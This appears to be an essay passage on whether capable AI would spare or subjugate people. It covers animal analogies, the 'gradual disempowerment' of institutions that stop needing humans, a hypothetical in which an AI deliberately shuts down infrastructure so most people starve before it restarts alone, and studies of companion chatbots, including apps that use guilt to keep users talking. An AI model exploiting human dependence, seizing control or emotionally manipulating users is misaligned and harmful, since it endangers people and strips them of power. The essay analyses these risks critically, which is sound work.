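Some optimists point to cases in which powerful creatures leave weaker ones alone. People could wipe out honeybees but keep them because they pollinate crops. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone and find it easier to catch rodents there. People ignore most other species. These optimists argue that greater ability makes it easier to cooperate with or avoid others as well as to destroy them, so there is no reason to expect a clever AI to choose destruction more often than animals do.

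A sample of living species is biased, however, because it leaves out the ones that went extinct. As people became more capable over thousands of years, many large animals died out, usually because people hunted them or wanted their land. Few of those people were hostile to the animals. In 2018 biologists estimated that livestock make up about 60 per cent of the weight of all mammals on earth, people about 36 per cent, and wild mammals 4 per cent.

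Bees are also hard to replace. Almond growers keep renting hives because nobody can build a cheap machine that pollinates an orchard as well as bees do. An AI that could design robots would depend less on people than growers depend on bees. Being useful also doesn't protect individual bees, and people would want an AI to protect them as individuals as well as keep the species alive. American commercial beekeepers lost more than half their colonies in the winter of 2024–25 and replaced them by splitting the surviving hives.

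If people did stay useful, they might become something like domestic animals. How well domestic animals live depends on what their keepers want from them. Cats give company, and many live long, comfortable lives. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, but farmers kill most of those they raise for meat at about six weeks old. Keepers also decide which animals breed. Cattle descend from the aurochs, a wild ox whose last known member died in Poland in 1627. An AI that kept people would likewise decide how many to keep and which qualities to encourage, which would be a form of subjugation even if the AI treated them kindly.

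### When institutions stop needing people

The other kind of dependence could harm people even if no AI ever attacked them, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their account, governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well partly because of laws and elections, and partly because these institutions have never been able to work without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people find them worth repeating. Someone who is needed can refuse, and institutions adjust to avoid refusals.

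If AI systems replaced people in each of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to people's needs. A company that kept human workers would lose business to one that didn't. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and relied on AI for its police and army could ignore strikes and protests. People might still own shares and vote, but they would have to rely on AI for advice, and owners with more AI could shape what others believed. Each step might seem sensible to the people taking it, but the changes would reinforce each other, since a government would find it hard to protect jobs if its revenue depended on the companies eliminating them.

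Oil-rich countries provide some evidence that people are better protected when their rulers depend on them. Their governments need little tax from citizens, and on average they have been less democratic than others, though political scientists dispute how much of this the oil explains. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. Mexico's villages also fit the argument, since laws broke up their communal land once the state no longer needed their tribute.

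Rich countries support many people whose labour nobody needs, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. But most pensioners once worked, have children who do, and vote in large numbers. It is less clear what would happen if nobody's work was needed and the support no longer came from people's children. In his exchange with Barnett, Dai argued that groups that consume much more than they produce have often lost their property, citing landlords after communist revolutions. Even after a peaceful settlement, he expected people to lose what they had through fraud, persuasion or blackmail, if it wasn't openly seized first. Landlords are a debatable example, because the revolutionaries also hated them for their power, but their case shows that legal ownership can vanish quickly when the people who enforce it change sides.

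Stock describes how an AI could deliberately use people's dependence against them. He supposes that over a century people let AI run their transport, power, farming and trade, and forget how to manage without it. Then one day it switches itself off everywhere. Most people starve within months, and because nobody knows who to blame, they don't attack the machines, which later start up again in a world they have to themselves. Stock says this would be trivial to carry out, though he doubts that any AI would do it. Calling it trivial seems wrong, because power stations and computers would have to survive without maintenance until the AI returned. But a government or company with the same control might be able to make people obey just by threatening to shut everything down for a day.

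### Attachment to AI companions

Chatbots that act as friends or partners are the nearest thing to marriage between people and AI. Millions of people use them, and some users describe themselves as married to one. In marriages between conquerors and conquered, the conqueror's attachment to a wife or child sometimes protected the conquered. The comparable protection for people would come from a chatbot's attachment to its user, but researchers can measure only the user's attachment.

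Researchers have begun to study what these relationships do to users, with mixed results. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments published in 2025 that people felt less lonely right after talking to a companion chatbot, about as much so as after talking to another person. Longer trials have been less encouraging:

- Researchers at MIT and OpenAI (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and assigned them at random to text or to different voices, and to personal or impersonal topics. These differences had little lasting effect. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but since they chose the amount themselves, their loneliness may have come first.
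- Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran month-long trials with more than 3,000 people and adjusted how strongly the AI tried to form a relationship with them. Talking about feelings with it every day brought no lasting benefit to their wellbeing. Over the month people enjoyed the conversations less, yet some signs of attachment grew.
- Psychologists at the University of British Columbia reported in 2026 that new students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student for two weeks became less lonely. Those who texted a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote a short daily journal entry.

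These trials lasted about a month at most, and most participants had not sought out an AI partner, so they can't show what years of such a relationship would do. They do suggest that people can grow more attached to an AI without benefiting from the relationship, which would benefit a company that earns money from their time. De Freitas and colleagues also found that several popular companion apps often answered a user's goodbye with guilt or other emotional pressure, and that this kept people talking.

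So far, people's attachment to AI has done more to protect AI systems than people. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth. Users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days the company gave it back to paying customers. But OpenAI still decided how long to keep the model, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.
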